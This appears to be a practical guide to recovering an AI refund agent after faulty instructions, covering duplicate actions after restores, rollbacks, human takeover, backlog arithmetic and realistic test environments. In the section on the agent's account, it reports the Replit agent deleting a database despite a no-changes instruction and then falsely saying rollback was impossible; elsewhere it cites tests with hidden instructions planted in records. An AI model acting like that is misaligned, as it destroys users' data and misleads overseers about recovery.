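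The most useful result came from switching off only reconciliation. The program still caused no duplicates, because the target recognised the identifiers. But in all 100 trials where it crashed after completing an action, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. With reconciliation on, this occurred in 0 trials. Preventing a duplicate refund doesn't ensure that the program can determine whether the first one went through, so a test should check both.

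When Xu removed the ledger and its related functions, 170 of 170 actions took effect without a final entry, compared with none in the full version. Successful recoveries fell from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300. Because Xu removed four functions together, the result can't show which of them mattered. The authorization check needed none of these functions. A simple version that rejected invalid permissions blocked all 100 unauthorized actions, while the version without the check let all 100 through.

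The full version ran at about one-seventh of the speed of the simplest one, completing 3 operations a second on Windows compared with 20.57. That could be too slow for a busy trading system, but it is more than enough for the refund agent, which handles one case a minute. The harder problem for a retailer is that the full version did not mark an action complete when it couldn't save its evidence, and 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved. A full disk could therefore leave a growing number of refunds open, so the retailer should decide beforehand whether the agent may continue when that happens.

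Xu acknowledges that the experiment tested one program on single machines, with a small test database in place of a real payment service, and that Xu built both the program and the target. The 7,513 trials reused the same 24 cases, so they provide much less evidence than 7,513 independent trials would. Results from the second platform show only that the same program behaves consistently. For 500 of the original lost-reply trials on each platform, Xu couldn't confirm that the failure had occurred as planned, so Xu ran the later set. The preprint hasn't passed peer review, and Xu hasn't released the code or full records. The counts are good evidence of how the parts work together in this program, but they don't predict how often a retailer's refunds would go wrong.

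### Restoring a checkpoint can repeat an action

A checkpoint is a snapshot of an agent's progress. Suppose the software saves one at 2:00, the agent sends a refund at 2:01, and the process crashes at 2:02. When the agent is restored from the checkpoint, its context contains an approved refund but no record of sending it, so it sends the refund again. Because the model writes the request from scratch, the payment provider may treat it as a new refund.

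Wang and colleagues explain this danger in their November 2026 study of long-running agents, citing other researchers' work, including a demonstration of a double payment. Their own 95 failed runs consisted of question answering and programming in closed environments, where no action changed an outside system, so they can't say how common the danger is.

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), a single-author study of five widely used agent frameworks, provides more direct evidence. Khan replaced the language model with fixed steps and counted how often each step took effect. In LangGraph, steps that had finished before a pause for human approval did not run again, but when Khan killed the process and resumed it, a finished step ran again even though LangGraph had already saved its result. CrewAI also repeated finished work after a restore, contrary to its documentation. A retailer that tests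 only the pause button could therefore miss this fault, so its test should also kill the process between a payment and the next checkpoint.

Starting too many copies of an agent causes a similar problem. Khan let several processes resume the same paused approval at once, and in 36 of 40 settings every process carried out the approved action. If two staff members each restart the refund agent, one approved refund could be paid twice.

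*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a log that sits between the agent and its tools. After a restore, a language model compares each new request with the logged ones. If the request has the same purpose as an earlier one, the software returns the recorded reply without acting again. If the recipient or amount differs, the software blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. This handles reworded requests, but the retailer would depend on a second language model to judge whether two refunds are the same.

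### The three unanswered refunds

The retailer looks up the three identifiers in the payment provider's records and finds that only two of the refunds went through. The agent has therefore paid 39 wrong refunds, and staff add the two new ones to the 37 they are already trying to recover.

Staff should also check the status of the remaining request with the provider. If the provider lists it as rejected or expired, it can no longer go through. If the provider has no record of it, the request might still arrive, so staff should ask the provider to block that identifier or, if the provider guarantees a maximum delay, wait that long and check again. Once they know the request can't go through, they close the ledger entry as "not paid" and make sure no retry job can pick it up.

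This customer's record is the only one of the 40 that staff can correct immediately. If the agent marked the order "refunded", they can change it back to "delivered, not refunded", because no money has gone out. They should also check whether the agent sent an email promising the refund. If it did, they need to send the customer a correction but don't need to ask for repayment.

### Returning to an earlier version

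The agent can't resume with the faulty instructions, so the retailer needs a version rollback, which restores the model, memory, prompt, tools and settings. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends keeping a full history of prompts, tool permissions and the limits on what an agent may decide. It advises teams to label one version as known-good and return to that one. The version just before the faulty one may be only an hour old and just as bad. AWS recommends rehearsing the rollback every quarter and sets a target of restoring the agent in under five minutes.

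Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. Li's instructions ended with a sentence asking the agent to perform every action exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that an immediate check could have resolved. The retailer should therefore store the exact text of its instructions with the results of the tests that version passed.

An agent's faulty notes can survive a rollback because many agents keep their notes in a separate database. Suppose the refund agent wrote "customers need not return goods first" during the 40 minutes. After staff restore the old instructions, the agent reads that note on its next case and may again approve a refund before the goods are returned. Staff have to remove notes from the faulty period and any later notes based on them, so each note needs a date and a source.

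An older copy of the memory helps only if it predates the error. Wang and colleagues looked for where each of their 95 failed runs first went wrong. They judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before that point would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. These numbers are rough because a language model made the judgements and the researchers didn't rerun the agents. They are still a reason to test the restored agent on the cases it got wrong.

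If an outside company hosts the model and has withdrawn it, requests to it will fail, or the company may direct them to a newer model that nobody has tested with the old prompt. In Li's experiment, two models behaved differently even with the same instructions, tools and faults. On faults that an immediate check could resolve, GPT-6 Sol caused no duplicates, while MAI-Code-1.1-Flash caused them in 43% of runs. The retailer should check withdrawal dates before it relies on an old version, and keep a tested fallback. If it has neither the old model nor a fallback, people will have to run the desk until it has tested a new version.

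### When a rollback made things worse

Removing a new version can also do harm if other parts of the system have changed with it. This happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a US share-trading firm whose automated system did not use a language model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the incident in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician had missed the eighth. A flag in an order switched the new code on. The same flag had once switched on an old function that Knight had stopped using but never deleted. When the market opened, flagged orders ran the new code on seven servers and the old function on the eighth. The old function no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

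Staff searched for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so incoming flagged orders triggered the old function on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, the firm made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million.

The old code had been harmless as long as nobody sent it flagged orders. Removing the new code didn't make the old code safe again, because the orders still carried the flag. The refund desk could have a similar problem if the retailer changed its order form on the same day as the agent's instructions, so that a blank return date now meant "not back yet" instead of "no return needed". The old instructions would then approve the cases they should refuse. Staff should keep the agent off during a rollback and test the restored version with the forms,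 tools and data it will use when it resumes.

### Checks before a restart

To confirm that the stop is complete before the refund agent resumes, staff should check that none of its processes or sub-agents are running, retry jobs are off, and the provider has received no new refund requests since the stop. They should also check that every ledger entry is either closed or has been taken over by a named person, with the agent unable to act on it.

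Staff then test the restored version in staging. They replay the 40 wrong cases, which the agent should refuse, and a set of valid ones, which it should approve. The valid cases are needed because an agent that refuses everything would pass a test of the 40 alone. Staff also kill the process just after a simulated payment and resume it to see whether the agent pays twice. Finally, they search the agent's memory for notes from the faulty period.

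The agent also needs an up-to-date queue. Clerks have settled cases since the stop, but a checkpoint saved before it still lists them as open. Staff remove these cases from the queue and record their results in the ledger, so the software can block a second refund even if an old job remains in the system.

Finally, one named person starts one copy of the agent, with a new key. AWS recommends giving a new version 5–10% of the work at first, and the same caution makes sense for a restored version. At 60 cases an hour, that is three to six, few enough for a clerk to compare each decision with the warehouse's list of returned goods before the money goes out.

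## Handing the work to people

After staff stop the refund agent at 2:40, customers keep asking for refunds at up to 60 an hour. Suppose the restored version passes its checks at 6:40 and three clerks run the desk for the four hours in between. They need 30 minutes to get going and then settle ten cases an hour each, which together is half the peak rate of requests.

### From the trigger to the first finished case

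Somebody first has to notice that the desk needs people. In the refund case, that might be a warehouse worker who sees a refund for goods that never arrived. Trouble at the company that hosts the model can also be hard to recognise. For about two and a quarter hours on 2 June 2026, some of OpenAI's services slowed down, and its coding tool Codex wrongly rejected requests with the code HTTP 429 (OpenAI, 2026). That code normally means that a customer has sent too many requests, so a team that received it could easily have looked for the fault in its own system. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) describes an incident on 16 July that lasted 3 hours and 45 minutes, with most of the errors in the first hour. During such an incident, an agent may finish some cases and drop others.

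The retailer should therefore base its trigger on its own work. It might call the clerks when ten customers have waited more than 15 minutes, or when a spot check of 20 decisions finds two wrong ones. The second trigger would catch the refund fault, which produces no queue.

Whoever decides to call in the clerks usually doesn't know how long they will be needed. When several AI services failed on 3 September 2026, the notice from Duke University's IT office (Duke OIT, *AI*, 2026) gave no estimated time for a fix. Waiting is tempting because the service may return in ten minutes and the clerks have other work.

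*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models this choice mathematically. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level reduced the time under human control and, when the AI started in control, raised incidents from about 5.1 to 6.2 per run. The model contains no data on people, so it can't predict what a manager would do, but it gives the retailer a reason to make takeovers easy. The person on shift could call the clerks after five minutes without asking a manager, and send them back if the service recovers.

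Each clerk then needs an account at the payment provider that can send money and still works after staff revoke the agent's key. The read-only key that staff use to look up payments is not enough. Unused accounts tend to fail when they are needed. The password may have expired, or the security code may go to the phone of someone who has left. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, advises removing the main model from a workflow before any real outage and checking whether employees can finish the same task by the fallback route, without requesting new access or waiting for engineers. Ticong had a second AI model in mind as the fallback, but the same test works for a clerk.

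The clerks then need to know which cases are open, what the agent has already done in each, and which 40 customers they must leave to the repair team. They also need the correct refund rules, which should come from the retailer's policy document because the error was in the agent's instructions.

At 3:10 a clerk opens the oldest case that isn't on the repair list. She looks up the order, finds the goods on the warehouse's returns list, and approves the refund. Before she sends the money, she enters the refund in the action ledger under the identifier the agent would have used for that order. If an old job later tries to pay the same refund, the payment provider will recognise the identifier. She then updates the record and emails the customer.

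### What goes into a handover record

The handover record shows the person taking over what the agent did, tried and left unfinished. It should let a clerk who has never seen the case take the next step without repeating an earlier one.

| The record has to contain | In the refund case | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| When and why the agent stopped | 2:40, no check on returned goods | The person who stopped it |
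| Actions that took effect | 37 refunds, with amounts and identifiers | Payment provider |
| Actions with an unknown outcome | 3 refunds | Action ledger, until someone has checked the provider |
| Open cases and the last completed step in each | Customers waiting since 2:40 | Queue and ledger |
| Promises made to customers | Emails announcing a refund | Mail system |
| Failed attempts | A refund to an expired card | Log of tool calls |
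| Cases to leave alone, and who has them | The 40 affected customers | Repair team |
| Rules now in force | No refund before the goods are back | Policy document |
| The agent's own explanation | "Customer says parcel was posted" | Agent's notes, marked as unchecked |

Software can fill in most of the record before anybody needs it. The clerks' half-hour is too short to assemble it from five systems, and the agent can't write a summary if the model is down. A program that copies the open ledger entries into a plain file every few minutes would still work.

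### What a successor gains from the record

The best measurements of a handover record's value come from programming, where one AI model took over from another. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) is named for the extra work of rediscovering what a predecessor did. The researchers began with 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults with tests that show whether a repair works. The model Qwen started each task, and they interrupted it at up to three points: after its first edit to the code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This gave 181 handoff points.

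At each point, a successor model received the same half-changed files, either alone or with Qwen's full log, a free-form summary, or notes in fixed fields. This made 724 runs for each of the three successors. The researchers counted "events", meaning the model's actions and its tools' outputs.

| Successor | Files only | With full log | With summary | With fixed-field notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
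| Qwen | 99 events, 46.4% solved | 41, 52.5% | 53, 51.4% | 55, 50.8% |
| Gemma | 49 events, 42.5% solved | 21, 49.2% | 33, 44.2% | 39, 43.6% |
| Devstral | 175 events, 34.3% solved | 73, 49.2% | 123, 43.6% | 125, 44.8% |

Passing on context cut the median number of events by 20 to 59% and the amount of text the models had to read by 42 to 63%. Success rates improved less, and less evenly. The full log raised the success rate for all three successors, by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points. The two kinds of notes clearly helped only Devstral, and the gains they brought Qwen and Gemma could be due to chance.

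All the successors were models, so these results suggest that a record would save people work but don't measure how much. The opening prompt in the full-log runs had a median length of 87,000 characters. A model can read that in moments, but a clerk handling ten cases an hour wouldn't have time to. The prompts with notes ran to about 10,000 characters, which is still several pages. KC and Budathoki also left the work of writing the notes out of their counts.

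How the notes failed is probably more useful to the retailer than the percentages. Some left out a warning or the exact test command the successor needed next. In other runs, the successor trusted its predecessor's interpretation and continued in an unproductive direction, even though every successor had instructions to treat the notes as history and check important claims. In one task, the fixed-field notes left it unclear whether the earlier tests had passed. The successor with those notes failed, while the ones with the full log or the summary succeeded. A refund record with the entry "payment handled" would cause the same trouble, so the entry needs to be as specific as "sent 2:31, no reply".

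More context can also hurt. In *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), a cheaper model began a programming task and a more capable one finished it. With the weaker model's full log, the stronger one closed 47% of the gap between the two models' success rates in a pair of Claude models and 36% in a pair of GPT models. With the edited files but not the log, it closed 64% and 84%. When the stronger model went first, withholding its log instead reduced the share of the gap that the weaker model closed, from 50% to 28% for Claude and from 79% to 53% for GPT.

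The two studies can be reconciled by comparing the abilities of predecessor and successor. KC and Budathoki did not deliberately create a gap in ability as the other study did, and Devstral, which solved the fewest tasks alone, gained the most from the log. A log seems to help when the predecessor was better at the task than the successor, and to mislead when it was worse. The clerks are better at applying the refund rules than the faulty agent was. If people respond to logs as the models did, the clerks should get the facts of each case first and the agent's reasoning only when they ask for it.

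Ganz and colleagues also compared continuing a task with restarting it. For the Claude pair, having the stronger model restart from the original task would have cost $0.90 a task, including the cheaper model's abandoned work, and solved 79.2% of tasks. Continuing from the full log cost $1.61 a task and solved 69.2%. A clerk can likewise restart a refund decision from the customer's original request, and often should. But restarting doesn't cancel a payment that has already gone out, so the list of completed actions is the one part of the record she always needs.

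### When the agent's account is wrong

The record needs sources other than the agent, as an incident with Replit's agent in July 2025 shows. Jason Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies from his database. It then told him that Replit's rollback couldn't restore a database and that it had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

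The agent had also admitted to the deletion, and that accurate confession made the false part of its account more dangerous, because a listener would have little reason to doubt the rest. If Lemkin had believed the false part, he might have spent days rebuilding records that he could restore with a rollback. He could verify what the agent said about the backups only by checking Replit's own list of saved versions or trying to restore one.

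The same rule applies at the refund desk, where the payment provider and the warehouse hold the reliable records. Clerks may still ask the agent why it approved a refund, since its answer could point to the faulty instruction, but they should check it against the actual instructions. KC and Budathoki divided their fixed-field notes in a similar way. Software filled in the changed files and the latest test result from logs, and the model wrote only the remaining fields, such as its understanding of the problem and what it was unsure about.

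### Studies of people taking over from agents

Very few studies have examined people who take over unfinished work from a software agent. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. They asked 20 people to work with an agent to complete 20 web tasks each, such as finding a flight within a budget. Participants could pause the agent, act themselves, and hand control back.

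People stepped in to correct mistakes, to add a preference they hadn't mentioned, or to get past things the agent couldn't operate, such as a drop-down menu. Some stopped the agent before it could do something irreversible. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by how they shared control. One group, called "Takeover", stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. Another handed control back after short corrections.

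On the ten tasks that everyone did, the human part took an average of 24 seconds out of 117. The retailer shouldn't use this as an estimate of takeover time. The participants didn't have to find a password, and they already had the context that a clerk arriving at 3:10 lacks, because they had started the task minutes earlier and could watch every step.

Even people watching an agent may have less context than expected. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on websites with "dark patterns", designs that trick users into unwanted choices. Supervision made participants less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks. But they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page, and 13 said they had to infer the agent's reasons for its actions. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said their attention moved elsewhere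 while an agent worked. Under time pressure, they cared more about finishing the task than about understanding how the agent had produced the result.

None of these studies tests how people take over an agent's half-finished work when they haven't watched the agent do it. A retailer would get better evidence about its own takeover from timing its clerks in a drill than from the published research.

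### Attention, readiness and skill

Older research on automation fills part of the gap. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must also take over when the automation fails. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest situations with the least practice. Bainbridge argued that this requires more skill than before, and that skills decline when people don't use them.

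She also cited earlier experiments on attention to argue that even a motivated person can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. She observed that operators who ran a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Her essay reports no new experiment, and a chemical plant changes while its operator is thinking, which a refund case mostly doesn't. But clerks taking over refund cases also need to form a picture of the situation, so the retailer's half-hour seems reasonable for those who know the desk but optimistic for others.

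*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents. When a system rarely needs help, the people overseeing it lose situation awareness, meaning they no longer perceive and understand what is going on. The paper cites developers who have become distant from the code they are supposed to review and struggle to fix simple problems in it. The paper draws on other people's research and reports, so it makes the problem plausible for office agents but doesn't measure how large it is.

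Driving researchers have timed how long people take to regain control from an automated car. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) put 26 people in a simulator of a car that drove itself at motorway speed and asked them to take the wheel in non-urgent situations. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 when they were reading. A review of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and slower when they were holding a phone or tablet.

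In another simulator study, by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, explains that drivers' attention to the road, understanding of it and ability to control the car develop at different rates, so the first movement of the wheel doesn't fully measure readiness.

The drivers' takeover times don't apply to office work, because a driver is already at the controls, while a clerk may have to walk over from another department and log in to four systems. The pattern is more useful. Someone who has just finished one case by hand may still be slow and make mistakes, so the retailer should count the takeover as complete when the clerks reach their planned rate with acceptable decisions. The effect of earlier experience also supports running drills, although the drivers' second attempt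 came soon after the first and a clerk's might come months later.

The best comparison for skill loss comes from flying. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. A refund clerk's work is nearly all thinking of this kind. However, 16 pilots is a small sample, and pilots have regular skill checks that refund clerks don't.

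Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI software that points out suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points may reflect lost skill or attention, but the researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of it.

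These doctors kept doing some examinations without help. After an agent has handled refunds for two years, a clerk may not have decided a single case alone, and new staff may never have learned how. The doctors' task also depends on spotting things by eye, so the size of their decline is weak evidence of how much refund decisions would worsen. The retailer can measure its clerks' skill by giving them 20 past cases with known answers. It could also maintain that skill by having clerks settle a small share of real cases every week, which would take a few hours of work and also expose broken log-ins.

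### Counting the backlog

A good takeover of one case doesn't show that people can carry the desk. For that the retailer needs four figures and some arithmetic. Let λ be the number of cases that arrive per hour, m the number people can settle per hour, T the length of the outage in hours, and d the delay before people start. Nobody settles anything during the delay, so the queue grows by λ an hour. Afterwards it grows by λ − m. The backlog B at the end of the outage is:

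B = λd + (λ − m)(T − d)

With 60 arrivals an hour, three clerks who together settle 30 an hour, a 4-hour outage and a 30-minute delay, the backlog is 60 × 0.5 + 30 × 3.5 = 135 cases. The formula holds only if the queue starts empty and people settle cases no faster than they arrive. If m is larger than λ, the clerks gradually catch up, and the backlog stops at zero.

The restored agent has to deal with new arrivals as well as the backlog. If it handles c cases an hour, the time it needs is:

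t = B / (c − λ)

The refund agent used to handle 60 cases an hour, the same rate at which new cases arrive, so at that speed it would never clear the backlog of 135 cases. An agent that handles 80 an hour can work through 20 old cases an hour and clear the backlog in 135 / 20 = 6.75 hours. Customers would then feel the effects of a 4-hour outage for almost 11 hours. The retailer has to know beforehand whether the agent can run faster and whether the payment provider will accept the extra requests.

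| Situation | Backlog after 4 hours | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Three clerks start after 30 minutes | 135 | 6.75 hours |
| Three clerks start at once | 120 | 6 hours |
| Four clerks start after 30 minutes | 100 | 5 hours |
| One of the three clerks repairs wrong refunds instead | 170 | 8.5 hours |
| Nobody takes over | 240 | 12 hours |

Removing the whole delay saves only 15 cases, while adding a fourth clerk saves 35, so in a long outage the number of clerks matters more than how quickly they start. The delay still matters because a customer who gets no answer for half an hour may call the shop and add to the work. Plans are most likely to miss the fourth row, because they often list the same people as both the repair team and the manual desk.

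Keeping the clerks on after 6:40 would help more than anything in the table. Together with the agent, they would settle 110 cases an hour while 60 new ones arrived, clearing the backlog in 2.7 hours, but the retailer would need to have asked them to stay late.

Real arrivals also come in bursts. If returns peak on Monday mornings, the retailer should use the Monday-morning arrival rate for λ. The clerks might first take customers whose refund is overdue by law and leave recent requests for the agent. This makes the wait less harmful, although it doesn't shorten the queue.

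### Hours without a model, and weeks without one

The value of T depends on why the agent is off. An outage may be short, as when services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI failed at overlapping times on 3 September 2026. OpenAI confirmed elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex in an incident notice. The copy kept by Pulsetic, a monitoring service, shows the incident lasting from 14:58 to 16:55 UTC (*Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex*, 2026). Pulsetic's copy of Anthropic's notice, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), shows errors on several Claude models from 13:26 and includes Anthropic's statement that the impact ended at 16:16. xAI's Grok failed for the longest time, 3 hours and 37 minutes, according to Ticong.

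Ticong calculated that all three services were down together for 93 minutes. Counting from the first entry in OpenAI's notice, which is later than Ticong's start time, gives 78 minutes. Either way, a retailer that used one of the three as the backup for another could have had no model for more than an hour. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reported that outages are common but that all three services seldom fail at once, and no provider has linked the incidents. Single failures still add up, and Notebookcheck put the downtime over 90 days at roughly eight hours for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude.

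For a two-hour outage, the formula gives a backlog of 75 cases with the three clerks and 120 without them. The retailer might decide that handling 45 cases isn't worth pulling three people off other work, and tell customers that refunds will be late. A takeover plan for outages of this length needs a few trained people nearby and a message to customers, and it wouldn't reduce the backlog if the clerks took two hours to start.

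Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers had been without the model for about 18 days.

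If 60 cases arrived every hour around the clock and three clerks were always on duty, the backlog would reach 12,975 after 18 days, and the restored agent would need another 27 days to clear it. To keep the queue from growing, the retailer would need six clerks on duty at all hours, or 18 eight-hour shifts a day. It would have to hire or borrow people, train them and pay them, which a runbook for one afternoon doesn't cover.

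The better plan for a long suspension is to use people only until another model can take over. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a customer could have moved its agent to one of them if it had already tested the agent's instructions with that model. If the retailer had not done this and needed two days for the tests, it would still build up a backlog of 1,455 cases with three clerks on duty the whole time, and the backlog would take about three days to clear. If it had done the tests in advance, the manual period might last an hour.

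The returning model also differed slightly from the original. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests it judges dangerous, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Refund decisions probably wouldn't trigger a filter built to stop cyberattacks, but an agent that writes software might now get some answers from a different model than the one its owner had tested. Customers therefore had reason to repeat their tests before handing work back, even if they had changed nothing themselves.

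At the start, nobody can tell the two kinds of interruption apart from the error messages alone, so the retailer needs a second decision point after the decision to call in the clerks. If the model isn't back after, say, four hours, or if the provider gives a legal reason for its absence, a named manager starts the long plan by testing the other model that evening and filling shifts for the next day.

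### Returning the work to the agent

The return at 6:40 is a second handover, from people to software. The clerks now know things the agent doesn't. They have settled up to 105 cases since 3:10, and some customers are waiting for a reply to a question that a clerk asked by phone. For each open case, the clerk writes down what she has promised and what still has to be done. If the phone call isn't in the record, the agent may ask the same question again or decide without the answer.

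A clerk who has started a case should keep it until she finishes it. The agent takes only cases that nobody has opened, and the software should lock each one to a single owner so that a clerk and the agent can't both pay it. Keeping half-finished cases away from the agent also leaves it much less to misunderstand.

The cautious restart described earlier, in which the restored version gets no more than a tenth of the work at first, temporarily lengthens the queue. If the agent takes 6 cases in the first hour and the clerks keep settling 30, the backlog grows by 24 to 159, and clearing it afterwards takes almost 8 hours instead of 6.75. Checking every decision is worth that delay. Running the agent at 80 cases an hour without the check would clear the queue sooner, but if the fault were still there, the agent would also send out 80 wrong refunds an hour.

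Staff also need a rule for when to release the clerks. One successful case isn't enough, because a provider can recover for some models before others. On 16 July, Anthropic was still recording errors on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after most of its other models had begun to recover. The retailer could require the agent to run at full speed for an hour with no wrong decisions in the sample, keep the clerks' accounts open until the next morning, and release the last clerk only when the queue is short enough for one person to finish by hand.

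## Building a test environment that resembles production

A copy of the refund desk can be good enough for checking the agent's decisions but useless for practising a recovery. Suppose it holds a hundred tidy orders and a simulated payment provider that confirms every refund within a second. Staff can replay the 40 wrong cases there and see whether the restored agent refuses them. But they can't practise handling a payment request that goes unanswered or an order that someone else edits while they repair it, and there may be no backup to restore.

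A test environment that is tidier than production also overstates how well the agent performs. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on 618 tasks from a simulated set of nine everyday apps, with and without four hazards. The hazards were a message from someone with no right to change the task, an instruction hidden in a record, a request to change something in an unrelated app, and a failed request that might or might not have taken effect. The average success rate fell from 69.5% without the hazards to 31.3% with all four.

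The ranking also changed. GPT-6 Astra came fifth in the clean world and first in the one with hazards, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from joint third to eighth, so a retailer that compares agents in a clean copy might choose the wrong one. The size of the drop depends on how the researchers wrote the hazards. Hidden instructions reduced successes by 3.6% when they were in an email and by 24.3% when they were in a text message. But all 16 models did worse with the hazards, and messages from the wrong person caused the largest drop on average. At the refund desk, such a message might come from a customer's brother asking for the money to go to his card, and the copy should contain a few emails like this.

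### What to copy

| Part of the live system | What the copy needs | What staff could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The same roles and limits for every key | A key that still works after the stop |
| Configuration | The same versions, time limits and automatic retries | A retry that resends a refund |
| Shape of the data | Old, incomplete and contradictory records | An undo that fails on orders with two payments |
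| Volume of data | As many records as production, at least for restore tests | A restore that takes hours |
| Other users | Staff and customers who keep changing orders | A repair that erases a clerk's work |
| Agent memory | Notes built up over weeks | A wrong note that survives a version rollback |
| Schedules | Every timed job, at its usual time | The hourly job that resends unconfirmed refunds |
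| Backups | The same storage place and deletion rights | Backups that disappear with the data |
| Monitoring and access tools | The alarms, screens and log-ins that responders will use | Responders who can't see the fault or get in |

Australian government agencies are supposed to match production's configuration, libraries and dependencies in staging. Software can check these by comparing two lists of settings, but permissions need more care. Developers may give test accounts broad rights to save themselves trouble, and a clerk can then reverse a refund in the drill that she couldn't reverse with her live account. The retailer should export the list of rights from production instead of setting them from memory. PocketOS's founder didn't know that his key allowed deletions, so he would have left that right out of a copy made from memory.

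Real customer records make realistic test data, but copying them exposes personal information. The retailer can replace names, addresses and card numbers while keeping unusual details, such as two partial refunds on one order or a missing delivery date. Invented records usually lack these details because nobody thinks to include them. Replacing email addresses also prevents customers from receiving confusing correction emails if the test environment can send mail after all.

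Data volume matters mainly for restores. If a restore takes 3 minutes in a staging environment that holds 2% of the retailer's orders, it would take two and a half hours in production, assuming the time grows in proportion to the data. It may not, so staff should restore a full-size copy at least once.

The 300 legitimate updates in the refund example came one every eight seconds. A small program can replay them from a recording of an ordinary afternoon. In a large database, however, random updates will almost never touch the 40 orders that staff are repairing, and updates to those orders are the ones that cause trouble. The retailer should deliberately include a few, such as a clerk marking an order "under investigation" just before someone restores its old status.

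Memory and scheduled jobs are easy to leave out of a test environment because both get in the way of ordinary testing. Li let nothing carry over between runs, which makes the runs comparable. But an agent that starts every drill with an empty memory has no earlier wrong notes to bring back after a version rollback, so the drill can't test for that failure. Drills also need to last long enough for scheduled jobs to run. If a drill runs from 2:00 to 2:50, it misses the job that resends unconfirmed refunds at 3:00, so staff should either stay past 3:00 or move the test environment's clock forward.

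A responder's live account can expire while its staging copy still works. Clerks should therefore also log in to their live emergency accounts from time to time, open one order and log out, which puts no money at risk.

### What a simulator gets wrong

The retailer can't copy its customers, its payment provider or the firm that runs its warehouse, so it needs simulators, which are programs or people that stand in for them. Payment providers commonly offer a test mode that accepts pretend cards, but it mainly helps developers check that their requests are well formed. A recovery drill must also simulate malfunctions in the provider's service.

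The test environment should first reproduce delays, because a provider that always answers immediately never leaves an action pending. Li's simulated services ran on an artificial clock, so a request could take two simulated hours without anyone waiting that long. Some records also lagged. A search of sent mail missed anything from the last two minutes, so an agent that searched too soon could conclude that it had never sent an email. When a run ended, Li let pending requests go through before counting the effects. The retailer should do the same in its drill, or it may record a clean result just before a second refund arrives.

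Simulators also tend to treat a request as either a success or a failure. Li included a batch that timed out after the first half had gone through, and a request that the network delivered twice. In the second case, the agent received an ordinary confirmation and had no reason to check further. The six strongest models ended up with a duplicate in 74% of those runs. Because this fault produces no error message, refund desk staff would find it only by comparing the provider's books with the action ledger.

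Simulated support desks can be unrealistically helpful. An agent in Li's experiment asked the simulated operator what had happened to a failed request and got the true answer after 15 simulated minutes. PocketOS waited far longer for an answer from Railway. The person who plays the payment provider in the drill should sometimes reply only that a colleague is looking into it.

Disputes take the longest to appear. A customer unhappy with a purchase can ask their card's bank to take the payment back from the retailer. Suppose one of the 37 customers did this on Monday and the agent wrongly refunded the same order on Tuesday. If the bank sides with the customer, the retailer pays twice and may not find out for weeks. A simulator that treats every refund as final will never produce this case, so someone has to add it and set the date on the artificial clock when the bank's notice arrives.

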